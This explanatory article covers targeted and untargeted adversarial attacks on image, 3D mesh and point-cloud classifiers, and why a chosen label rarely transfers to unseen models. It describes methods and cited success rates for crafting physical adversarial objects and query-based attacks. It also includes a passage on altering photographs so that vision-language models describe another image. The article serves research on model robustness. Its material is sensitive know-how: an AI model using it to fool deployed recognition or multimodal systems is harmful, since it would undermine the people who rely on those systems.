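# Transferable targeted adversarial attacks on 3D objects: why a chosen class is harder to force than any error

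## What are targeted, untargeted and transfer attacks on a 3D object?

An attacker makes an adversarial 3D object by altering an object's surface colours or shape, usually slightly, so that a computer vision model misclassifies it from many viewpoints. For example, a person still sees a turtle, but the model gives it another label. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Either kind of attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker used to design the object.

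Research on adversarial attacks began with flat images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for pictures with barely perceptible changes that flip a network's answer. Kurakin and colleagues then brought such pictures into the physical world by printing them, according to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made the first 3D-printed adversarial objects, described in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An image classifier mostly labelled their turtle "rifle" and their baseball "espresso".

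### Logits, softmax and loss

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photo collection behind most of the classifiers in this literature, has 1,000 labels. The network first computes a raw score for each label. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_m, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

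p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

The classifier returns the label with the largest p_i, which is also the label with the largest logit. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit some label k:

L(x, k) = −log p_k(x)

The loss is close to zero when k has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as p_k approaches zero. During training, a developer adjusts the network's weights to lower L(x, y), where y is the true label. An attacker adjusts the input instead. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, classifies this as "evasion", separate from attacks that tamper with the training data.

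The altered input x' is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and it stays close to x, meaning that the distance d(x, x') is at most ε. For images, d is often the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. The mismatch is worse for objects that people can walk around.

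### Two goals and two loss functions

With that notation the two goals take a line each, both subject to d(x, x') ≤ ε:

Untargeted: f(x') ≠ y

Targeted: f(x') = t, for a chosen t ≠ y

Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success. The reverse holds only when there are two labels, as in a detector that sorts pictures into real and fake. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) suggests that both attacks can also be treated as targeted, with different sets of acceptable labels. On ImageNet, the untargeted attacker accepts any of 999 labels, while the targeted attacker accepts only one.

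Each goal has its own loss function:

Untargeted: maximise L(x', y) = −log p_y(x')

Targeted: minimise L(x', t) = −log p_t(x')

The untargeted loss pushes the input away from the true label without specifying which class it ends up in, while the targeted loss pulls it towards t. Published attacks use different formulas but keep these aims. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses log(1 − p_y) for the untargeted loss and cross-entropy for the targeted one. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) defines the targeted loss as the largest rival logit minus the target's logit, cut off at zero, so the loss stops pulling the input once t has the largest logit.

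### A four-class example

Suppose a classifier with four labels is given a picture of a cup. Its logits are 5.0 for cup, 4.8 for coffee mug, 3.0 for teapot and 0.0 for rifle, so coffee mug is almost tied with the correct label and rifle is far behind. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a specific one, in this case rifle.

The derivative of L(x, k) with respect to a logit z_i is p_i, less 1 if i is the label k itself. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each attacker can move the logits directly, along the gradient at the starting point, by some multiple s of it. (A real attacker can change only the input, and recomputes the gradient after each small step.)

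| Label | Starting logit | Starting probability | Untargeted, s = 0.25 | Targeted at rifle, s = 2.5 | Targeted at rifle, s = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup (true) | 5.00 | 51.0% | 4.88 | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| Coffee mug | 4.80 | 41.8% | 4.90 | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Teapot | 3.00 | 6.9% | 3.02 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| Rifle | 0.00 | 0.3% | 0.00 | 2.49 | 3.49 |
| Label returned | cup | | coffee mug | coffee mug | rifle |

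The untargeted loss lowers the cup score at a rate of 0.490 and raises the coffee mug score at a rate of 0.418, so the gap of 0.2 between them closes at s ≈ 0.22 and the attack succeeds. The loss doesn't target coffee mug; the attack produces that label because it was the nearest one.

The targeted loss raises the rifle logit at a rate of 0.997 and lowers all the others, but it has to close a gap of five logits. At s = 0.22 the label is still cup. At s ≈ 2.16 coffee mug overtakes cup, because cup is falling faster, and the targeted attack has so far achieved only an untargeted success. Rifle passes cup at s ≈ 3.32 but stays below coffee mug until s ≈ 3.39, when it takes the lead. An untargeted attack needs any one wrong label to score above the true label, while a targeted attack needs one particular label to score above all the others, and the last label it overtakes may not be the true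 one.

The two gradients have different lengths, so the multiples can't be compared as distances. The shortest possible moves in logit space are about 0.14 for any error and 4.0 for "rifle". The gap is this large because of the chosen target. If the second attacker had chosen "coffee mug" instead, the targeted loss would have succeeded at s ≈ 0.18, slightly before the untargeted one.

Carlini and Wagner make the same point in general terms. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input. They therefore report three figures for a targeted attack, for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest. A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these cases it covers.

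### From pixels to objects

An image classifier receives only a picture of a 3D object, so the attacker needs a description of the object and a way to draw it. The usual description is a textured mesh. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026) defines a mesh as a set of vertices plus the edges and faces that join them, and colour can be stored either at the vertices or in a flat image wrapped round the surface. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) writes the mesh as three lists: the x, y, z coordinates of n vertices, their red, green and blue values, and m triangles that record which vertices belong together. Its attack changes the coordinates and colours but not the triangles, because connecting the vertices differently would badly distort the shape.

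A point cloud consists of n points on the object's surface, each with three coordinates, and has no triangles. Depth cameras and lidar scanners produce data in this form, and some networks take it as input directly, without an image in between. An attacker can shift the points or, as Xiang and colleagues point out, add new ones anywhere in space, whereas pixels can't be added to an image of fixed size. They studied only targeted attacks, on the grounds that their methods achieve untargeted ones more easily.

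For a mesh, the drawing step is rendering. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) writes the rendered image as I = R(S; P, L), where S is the object, P the camera settings and L the lighting (not the loss, which is also written L). The attacker may change only S, and can't set pixels independently because shape, texture and lighting jointly determine all of them.

To improve S step by step, the attacker needs to trace the classifier's loss back through R to the object. This is easier for colour than for shape. With the pose and lighting fixed, Athalye and colleagues model each pixel as a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, which is easy to differentiate. For shape, the difficulty is that an ordinary renderer finds the triangles that cover a pixel and displays the nearest, so a small movement of a vertex either leaves that choice unchanged or abruptly switches the pixel to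 another triangle. *GenDR* (2022) notes that conventional renderers are differentiable almost everywhere, though this does not make their gradients useful. A differentiable renderer replaces the jumps with smooth approximations or supplies substitute gradients. This can make the picture blurrier, according to the survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020).

The objective for a targeted 3D attack, in the form that Huang and colleagues give it, then has two parts. Writing R(S', v) for the picture of the altered object S' from viewpoint v, the attacker looks for the S' that minimises

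average over v of L(R(S', v), t) + β · D(S', S)

An untargeted attack replaces the loss with −L(R(S', v), y). Averaging over viewpoints optimises a single object for many of them, and attackers usually also average over random lighting and camera effects. D penalises visible change, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Athalye and colleagues measure D on the rendered pictures instead of on the texture, because the pictures are what a viewer or a classifier receives. An attack with a low average loss can still fail from some angles, so researchers normally report the share of views from which it succeeds.

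In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and colleagues (2026) directly compare targeted and untargeted attacks under an objective of this kind, although they project patterns of light onto real objects instead of repainting a mesh. They optimised each pattern against three known classifiers and photographed the scenes from 20 camera positions not used in the optimisation. Averaged over five scenes, the untargeted attack succeeded in 74.89% of cases and the targeted attack in 32.00%.

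### Surrogate, victim and the counting of success

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires the model's weights. An attack with this access is called white-box, as opposed to black-box. A transfer attack is a black-box attack in which the attacker crafts the object on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then presents it to the victim model. In the strict version that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out, the attacker sends the victim no queries while crafting the attack. Some other black-box attacks query the victim and use its outputs to refine the object.

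*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much less often even an untargeted attack can succeed on a model other than the one it was crafted on. A standard iterative attack crafted on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images, but it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% and ViT, a transformer, on 7.5%.

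Let g denote the victim model. The untargeted success rate is the share of attacked inputs with g(x') ≠ y, and the targeted success rate is the share with g(x') = t. An attack crafted with one goal can be scored by the other. In early work, Szegedy and colleagues searched for changes that produced a chosen label (in one set of their pictures, every image was classified as "ostrich"), but when they tested such images on other networks, they counted errors of any kind. Their finding that adversarial examples transfer was therefore about untargeted success.

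In 100 photographs of the printed turtle made by Athalye and colleagues, the classifier returned "rifle" in 82, another wrong label in 16 and a correct label in 2. The targeted success rate is therefore 82% and the untargeted rate 98%. For their printed baseball, the rates are 59% and 90%. Both objects were tested on the model they were made to fool, so neither result measures transfer. Athalye and colleagues accepted any of ImageNet's five turtle labels as correct, so mistaking one kind of turtle for another did not count as a success for the attack.

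Papers also differ in vocabulary. Liu and colleagues report untargeted transfer as "accuracy", the share of attacked images that the victim still labels correctly, so an accuracy of 19% is an untargeted success rate of 81%. Their "matching rate" is the targeted success rate. *Defense That Attacks* calls the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class. Huang and colleagues list all the models they test, including the surrogate, under "victim model" and mark the surrogate's results with a star. They measure the success rate for one object as the share of 100 random renderings that receive the target label, then average over objects. This average doesn't show how success is spread across objects, so 50% could mean that each object succeeds in half its renderings, or that half the objects always succeed and the rest never do.

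The choice of which inputs to count affects the untargeted success rate more than the targeted one. In simulated tests by Athalye and colleagues, the classifier labelled unaltered objects correctly in only 68.8% of views, so an untargeted attack that did nothing would score about 31% if all views were counted. The target label appeared on unaltered objects in 0.01% of views, so a targeted attack that did nothing would score almost zero. The usual remedy, which *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) describes explicitly, is to count only inputs that the victim model classified correctly before the attack. Liu and colleagues went further and kept only images that all five of their models classified correctly. If a paper does neither, its untargeted rate includes mistakes the victim would have made anyway, which exaggerates the gap between untargeted and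 targeted success.

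## How much harder is a chosen class when the attacker can see the model?

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can reach almost any target class, but has to change the input more than an untargeted attacker would. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest successful change to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs classified by Inception v3, a convolutional network. They measured each change as Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1). Every attack succeeded, and the mean distance was 0.32 for any error, 0.96 for an average target class and 2.22 for the least likely class. Forcing a chosen class therefore required a change three to seven times as large. Even a distance of 2.22, spread over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour photograph, is a typical change of about 0.004 per value, or roughly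 one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

To force a chosen class, the attacker has to work in small steps. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tried a single-step attack on 18 ImageNet models, computing the gradient once and moving every pixel by the same amount towards a random target class. It reached the target in fewer than 3% of cases, and larger steps lowered the success rate. Ten smaller steps, with a fresh gradient each time, worked well on all 18 models, and attacks that search for the smallest change succeeded close to 100% of the time on almost all of them. This is probably because a gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computes it, so a single step is often enough to cross the nearest boundary but not to reach a distant class.

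More recent methods show the same pattern, with exceptions. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, several targeted attacks crafted on ResNet-50 make that network predict the chosen class in 97% to 100% of cases. An attack that only raises the target's logit succeeds in 57.2% of cases, and one that blends regions of altered images during the search succeeds in 34.3%. All of these attacks were tested on the same network, so the low rates reflect the methods and their settings.

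### Concentration of measure

High-dimensional geometry is one explanation for why forcing a chosen label requires moving an image only a few times as far as causing any error. An image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the volume lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space, which is called concentration of measure.

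*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with a sphere. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip reaching 0.1 radii south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a half sphere plus the same strip covers at least 99.6%, by the bound the paper uses. Any other region that covers half the surface grows at least as much when a strip of the same width is added around it.

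With many labels, the region for "cup" normally fills less than half of the cube, so everything outside it fills more than half. Almost every point is therefore close to the outside, including most points in the cup region, and an untargeted attack on those points needs only a small change. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the general result that any division of such a space into a few parts of non-negligible size leaves most points close to a part other than their own.

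If a region fills half of the cube, at most e^(−πε²) of the cube's volume lies farther than ε from it. This bound is about 4% at a distance of 1 and about 0.0003% at a distance of 2, for every n. The cube's diagonal, √n, is 111 for a 64 × 64 colour image and 388 for a 224 × 224 one, so a fixed distance means a smaller change to each value as the image gets larger.

### From any error to one label

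The region for a single target class may fill far less than half of the cube, so this argument doesn't cover it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument with a theorem that expands the target region in two stages.

Suppose the target region has a volume of at least V_0. The attacker's first allowance is a distance ε_0, just large enough that e^(−πε_0²) falls below V_0. Expanding the target region by ε_0 makes it fill at least half of the cube. If it didn't, the points farther than ε_0 from the target region would fill more than half. By concentration, everything except a volume smaller than V_0 would then lie within ε_0 of those points. Since the target region has a volume of at least V_0, part of it would also lie within ε_0 of those points, which contradicts their being farther than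 ε_0 from it.

Once the expanded region fills half of the cube, the untargeted argument applies. A further expansion by ε leaves out at most e^(−πε²) of the volume. The price of choosing the label is therefore the extra distance

ε_0 ≈ √(ln(1/V_0) / π)

The extra distance depends only weakly on V_0, the size of the target region, and does not depend on n. If 1,000 labels share the cube equally, V_0 is 1/1000 and the extra distance is about 1.48. For a region a million times smaller, it is about 2.57.

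Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report distortion as mean squared error, which is the squared distance divided by n. In these terms the targeted attack costs (1 + ε_0/ε)² times as much as the untargeted one. Suppose the untargeted attack makes a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per value, so that ε = 0.01√n, and keep V_0 at 1/1000:

| Colour image | n | ε | Targeted distortion ÷ untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
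| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.11 | 5.5 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.88 | 1.9 |

As n grows, the ratio approaches 1. The paper's final formula doubles the extra term to leave some slack, which raises the two ratios to about 13.5 and 3.1 but gives the same limit. These ratios compare distances guaranteed to be sufficient, and a real attack may need a smaller distance.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

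The argument so far concerns volumes, but an attacker starts from real images. To connect the two, the theorem assumes that as n grows, the images of each class stay spread out, with a density below a fixed limit, and V_0 does not shrink.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes violate the density assumption. To make the calculation possible, they used flips, crops and filters to produce at least 30,000 images per class. They then fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). If the density had a fixed limit, λ would have to shrink towards zero as n grows. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ instead rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. At λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker changes the pixel values by about half of their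 full range, which would ruin the picture. Shafahi and colleagues had already argued, for untargeted attacks, that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions.

The assumption about V_0 is also doubtful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend it by arguing that m regions have an average volume of 1/m, and that an accurate classifier has to give each class a non-negligible part of the cube. Their own measurements weaken this defence. If the real images of a class occupy a vanishing part of the cube, a classifier can label them all correctly while giving that class very little volume. If the volume of a target region fell as e^(−an), for some positive a, the extra distance would be √(an/π). This distance would grow as fast as the cube's diagonal, so the relative difficulty of targeting would not fade.

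### The measured cost

The theorem therefore can't establish how much harder it is to force a chosen class on photographs, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this separately. They used three image collections: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with AI-generated pictures that the network must trace to one of 10 image generators. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes to vary n without changing the content.

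For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, ordinarily and with each of three defences, and kept whichever of the 16 networks best resisted untargeted attack. In 11 of the 12 cases, that network had also trained on attacked images. They then recorded the distortion at which each kind of attack succeeded on 90% of the images. The table gives the targeted distortion divided by the untargeted one.

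| Collection | Target class | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

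These are ratios of squared distances, so an average target class requires about 1.5 to 2 times the distance of an untargeted attack, and the hardest requires about 1.7 to 2.5 times. On VegSeed, some target labels needed substantially larger changes than others at every size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked every pair of true and target classes and found none that was practically unreachable.

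The ratios mostly fall as the images grow, except for ResynthDB, where they drop at 128 × 128 and then rise to slightly above where they started. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the changes at the largest sizes are so small that numerical noise affects the ratio. The choice of network may also contribute. The most robust ResynthDB network has a different architecture at 256 × 256 and another at 400 × 400, which shrinks every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it. That row therefore mixes the effects of image size and architecture.

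The theorem also predicts, more specifically, that the extra distance is independent of n, which the data allow us to check roughly. Converting the 90% figures for an average target class back to distances gives an extra distance between 0.7 and 3.2 in all 12 cases, while the cube's diagonal grows more than sixfold. The extra distance has no clear trend on VegSeed, but it rises steadily from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30. The formula gives about 0.9 to 1.0 for 10 to 30 regions of equal size, so its prediction is roughly the right size, even though the assumptions behind it fail.

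The ratios are larger on Inception v3 mainly because an untargeted attack on that undefended network needs to move the image only a short distance. Squaring Carlini and Wagner's distances gives ratios of 9 for an average target class and 48 for the least likely one, far above anything in the table, but the extra distances, unsquared, are only 0.64 and 1.90.

### When the target is a whole description

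Some targets remain hard to reach even with white-box access. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacked four models that describe pictures. It paired 1,000 photographs at random with other photographs, then altered each one to try to make the model describe its partner instead. A separate language model judged whether the descriptions matched. When each pixel value could change by up to 5% of its range, untargeted attacks succeeded in at least 93% of cases on every model, but targeted success ranged from 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% on Granite-Vision. Larger changes raised the best result only to 47.1% and did not help on Phi-3.5-Vision.

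This test is harder than forcing a class label for two reasons. Zini and colleagues used gradients from each model's image encoder, not from the language model that writes the description, so they optimised the final output only indirectly. The description also had to match a particular photograph, which is a much narrower goal than one label out of 1,000.

### Point clouds

Targeted attacks also work on networks that take 3D shapes directly. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) attacked PointNet, a widely used point-cloud classifier, on 16 kinds of object. Averaged over all pairs of true and target classes, the attack produced the chosen label in 79.6% of cases, with an average confidence of 97.0%. The untargeted version succeeded in 74.2% of cases, but its limit on the size of the change was only one-fifth as high. Liu,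 Yu and Su gave the targeted attack the higher limit because they expected it to be more difficult, so the success rates don't show that targeting was easier.

The 16 classes were chosen to be clearly distinct because the full set of 40 includes pairs that even people confuse, such as chair and stool. On the full set, the same untargeted attack succeeded 90.1% of the time. Similar classes make an untargeted attack easier, as the coffee mug class did for the cup.

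Xiang and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of the change and searched for the smallest one that worked. They took 250 point clouds from 10 classes and aimed each at the nine other classes. By shifting points, they reached the target on PointNet in all 2,250 cases, although the hardest pair of classes needed more than five times the distance of the easiest. Their success rate fell only when they restricted the kind of change. Adding one compact cluster of points worked in 78.8% of cases, and adding three clusters worked in 99.3%. Adding one small airplane shape worked in 54.6%.

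When Xiang and colleagues tested the altered clouds on other networks, however, the chosen label hardly ever appeared, even on a second PointNet that differed only in its random starting weights. The difficulty of forcing a label on a model the attacker can see doesn't explain this failure, because the clouds had already produced the chosen label on that model.

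## What happens to the chosen label on a model the attacker has never seen?

Companies seldom publish the weights of the classifiers in their products, so an attacker usually can't compute the gradients of the victim model. The attacker must either query that model while crafting the attack or craft the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it to transfer.

### The price of asking the victim

Many systems return only a label, without probabilities. An attack on such a system picks a direction away from the original picture and uses binary search to find how far it must go to get a label the attacker accepts. It then changes the direction slightly, checks whether that distance has shrunk, and repeats. Each query reveals very little, so the search takes thousands of them.

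*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives its results for two established attacks, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, against the transformer ViT. Each figure is the average Euclidean distance between the original photograph and the closest altered version whose label counts as a success.

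| Queries | Sign-OPT, untargeted | Sign-OPT, targeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 55.9 | 37.8 | 61.5 |
| 2,000 | 25.3 | 41.9 | 19.4 | 44.9 |
| 5,000 | 8.6 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 23.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| 20,000 | – | 8.3 | – | 8.9 |

Both targeted attacks needed about 20,000 queries to get as close to the original as their untargeted versions got with 5,000. This fourfold gap probably understates how much harder it is to force a chosen class, because Ma and colleagues used the next label on ImageNet's list as the target, and neighboring labels are often similar (more than a hundred dog breeds are listed in a row).

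An attacker can use a script to send 20,000 queries to an online service that accepts uploaded pictures. If the victim model takes images only from its own camera, each query that changes the object's colours or shape means making another object. At an hour each, printing 20,000 objects would take more than two years without a break. The attacker would also have to repeat each trial from several viewpoints and find out what label the model gave, which a car or a robot doesn't display. The search depends on comparing trials, and small differences in lighting and camera angle would make those comparisons less reliable. Projected patterns of light are easier to change than plastic or paint, but the other difficulties remain. With transfer, the attacker does the trial and error on their own computer, where the object is only a file, and needs to make only one physical object.

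An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Ma and colleagues used gradients from surrogate models to guide the search. After 2,000 queries to ViT, guidance from two surrogates cut the untargeted distance from 25.3 to 11.3. The same method cut the targeted distance only from 41.9 to 40.0, and from 5,000 queries onwards it did worse than Sign-OPT without guidance. Against Inception-v4, with two related networks as surrogates, the guidance helped the targeted attack more, reducing its distance from 32.1 to 23.0 after 8,000 queries. A direction that leads to the target class on the victim may not lead there on the surrogate, so Ma and colleagues had to give the surrogate a substitute target. An attacker who relies on transfer alone has the reverse problem, because a direction that leads to the target class on the surrogate may not lead there on the victim, and there are no query results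 to correct it.

### Five ImageNet networks

Early tests of transfer used small collections such as handwritten digits and counted errors of any kind. In 2016 Liu and colleagues made the first ImageNet measurement that also covered whether the target label carries over. They used each of five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) to alter 100 photographs, then tested the altered photographs on the other four. For the targeted attack, they hand-picked target classes far in meaning from the true labels. The table averages their results over the four test networks.

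| Surrogate | Untargeted attack: any error | Targeted attack: target label | Targeted attack: target label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 67.5% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Across single pairs of networks, untargeted attacks succeeded on 61% to 95% of the 100 photographs, and targeted attacks on 0% to 4%, even though every photograph had received its target label on the surrogate. When Liu and colleagues made the changes about a third larger, the targeted rate was still only 0% to 5%. They obtained much higher targeted rates only by attacking several surrogates at once.

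Untargeted transfer, by contrast, hardly depended on precision. A single-step attack usually misses the target class even on its own surrogate, but its untargeted errors transferred in 75% to 93% of cases. It also mattered little whether the two networks were related. Errors transferred between two ResNets 81% of the time and between other pairs 79%. Relatedness mattered more for the target label, which reached the victim's top five labels in 8.5% of cases between ResNets and 2.6% otherwise, although these percentages rest on small counts.

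The high untargeted rates depended partly on large changes to the photographs, typically about 23 brightness levels out of 255 per value. That is some twenty times what Carlini and Wagner needed to force the least likely class on a network they could inspect. With changes of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels, Liu and colleagues still fooled every surrogate on every photograph, but the other networks misclassified only 0% to 16% of them. When they instead added random noise of the larger size, the five networks misclassified between 14% and 33% of the photographs but never gave the target label. Some of the untargeted success therefore reflects how poorly these networks classify any degraded picture, which does not explain the rare targeted successes.

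Liu and colleagues then sent the targeted photographs crafted on VGG-16 to Clarifai.com, a commercial service with its own training data and list of labels. They judged that 57% of the photographs received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% received labels close to the target class.

### Can the attacker know in advance?

Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that averages like these measure the wrong thing for many attackers. Someone who wants to walk past an airport's face recognition system gets one attempt, so they need to know whether a specific disguise will work on that system. An attack that transfers 80% of the time still leaves a one-in-five chance of detection.

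Katzir and Elovici tested how predictable that is under conditions that favored the attacker. The surrogate and its 100 victim models shared an architecture, a training method and a training set, and differed only in their random initial weights. From each of 1,000 handwritten digits, they made 100 adversarial versions. On average, a version fooled 8% of the victims, and 2% of the victims gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. No digit kept that label on more than 60% of the victims. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the averages were 36% and 23%.

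These figures measure something slightly different from targeted success as defined here, because Katzir and Elovici count a transfer as targeted whenever the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, even if nobody chose that label in advance. By that measure, nearly two-thirds of the transferred errors on CIFAR-10 kept their label, a much higher share than on ImageNet. Models are more likely to give the same wrong label when there are ten classes instead of 1,000, and the victims were near-copies of the surrogate. The attack also stops just beyond the surrogate's boundary, so a victim whose boundary lies a little farther out still classifies the image correctly. A larger change to the image would probably have transferred more often, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

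Another experiment by Katzir and Elovici matters more for an attacker with one object to place. They trained two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights and used identical attack settings to craft matching sets of pictures on both. After excluding pictures that fooled no victim, they found that matching pictures had the same outcome in 27% of untargeted cases and 14% of targeted ones. An attacker who tests on a copy of the victim, even one with the right architecture and training data, therefore learns little about what the victim will do.

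They conclude from this that transfer poses little threat to real systems. That follows for an attacker who must not fail. An attacker who can put out many objects and wait for one to work needs only a tolerable average success rate, which for a chosen label on ImageNet was under 2%.

### Point clouds

Networks that take 3D shapes directly as input show the same split, at lower rates. *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compared the two goals on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed shapes in 40 classes, with 2,468 shapes set aside for testing. It used an existing method, the kNN attack, which moves points but penalises any that end up far from their neighbours. The table shows the results when three other networks classified point clouds crafted on PointNet.

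| Victim | Untargeted attack: any error | Targeted attack: any error | Targeted attack: target label | Target label expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 11.0% | 19.5% | 0.65% | 0.50% |
| PointConv | 3.8% | 23.3% | 1.18% | 0.60% |
| DGCNN | 10.2% | 19.5% | 1.18% | 0.50% |

On PointNet itself, both versions of the attack succeeded every time.

Oddly, the targeted attack seems to cause more errors than the untargeted one. Much of the difference comes from how the errors were counted. For the untargeted attack, Zhang and colleagues counted only shapes that the victim had classified correctly beforehand. For the targeted attack, they report accuracy over all the test shapes, which also reflects mistakes the victim would have made anyway, and most such classifiers misclassify at least 6% of unaltered shapes. The rest of the difference probably comes from the larger changes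 a targeted attack has to make.

The last column is a calculation, not a measurement. Suppose that a victim misreads 20% of the altered shapes for reasons that have nothing to do with the target class. With 40 classes there are 39 wrong labels, so if the errors spread evenly, each label receives

20% / 39 ≈ 0.5%

and a targeted attack that had no influence on the victim's choice of label would still "succeed" on one shape in 200. The table applies the same division to each victim's own error rate.

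Errors aren't spread evenly, since a network that misclassifies a chair is more likely to label it "stool" than "airplane". If the attacker picks the target class at random from the wrong labels, this unevenness doesn't change the average chance rate, because each wrong label is equally likely to be the target. A target picked by hand can have a chance rate well above or below 0.5%.

Transfer to PointNet++ is barely above this baseline. A rate of 0.65% is 16 shapes out of 2,468, where chance alone would give about 12, and a difference of four could easily be luck. The attack transfers weakly to PointConv and DGCNN, where the target label appeared on 29 shapes each, compared with about 15 and 12 expected by chance, respectively. The highest rate for any pair of networks was 3.57%, about five times the chance rate, for point clouds crafted on PointConv and tested on PointNet++.

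The same calculation makes the ImageNet results look a little better. Even if the victim model misclassified every photograph, each of the 999 wrong labels would receive only 0.1% of the answers on average. The 1.6% average that Liu and colleagues measured is at least 15 times that baseline. Two attacks with targeted success rates of about 1% can therefore compare quite differently with their baselines, depending on how many labels the victim model has, though both still fail about 99 times in 100.

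### One experiment, several success rates

The choice of denominator can change a targeted success rate severalfold. When Zhang and colleagues crafted targeted point clouds on DGCNN, 59.9% of all shapes reached the target class on DGCNN and 2.0% did on PointConv. Counting only the clouds that succeeded on DGCNN would give a PointConv rate of up to 3.4%. Among PointConv's errors, 6.0% carried the target label. Each PointConv rate is correct but needs its own baseline. By chance, the target label would appear on 0.9% of all shapes and 2.6% of the errors.

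Counting the top five labels instead of only the top one raises the targeted success rate and lowers the untargeted one. A targeted attack then succeeds if the target label is among the victim's five highest-scoring labels, and Liu and colleagues' average rate rises from 1.6% to 4.4%. An untargeted attack succeeds only if the true label falls out of the top five, and the average rate drops from 80% to 58%. On the same pictures, the untargeted rate therefore goes from about 50 times the targeted rate to 13 times. A target label in second to fifth place still shows that the attack moved the victim towards the target, but a system that acts on its highest-scoring label would not make the chosen error.

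A victim model's own mistakes can considerably inflate an untargeted attack's success rate. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects with clutter and missing parts. An attack by Xiang and colleagues, crafted on PointNet, fooled a newer network, Point-PN, on 1.2% of the ModelNet40 shapes and 27.3% of the scans. Pang and colleagues attribute the higher rates on ScanObjectNN to the victim models' poor performance on real scans rather than to the attacks.

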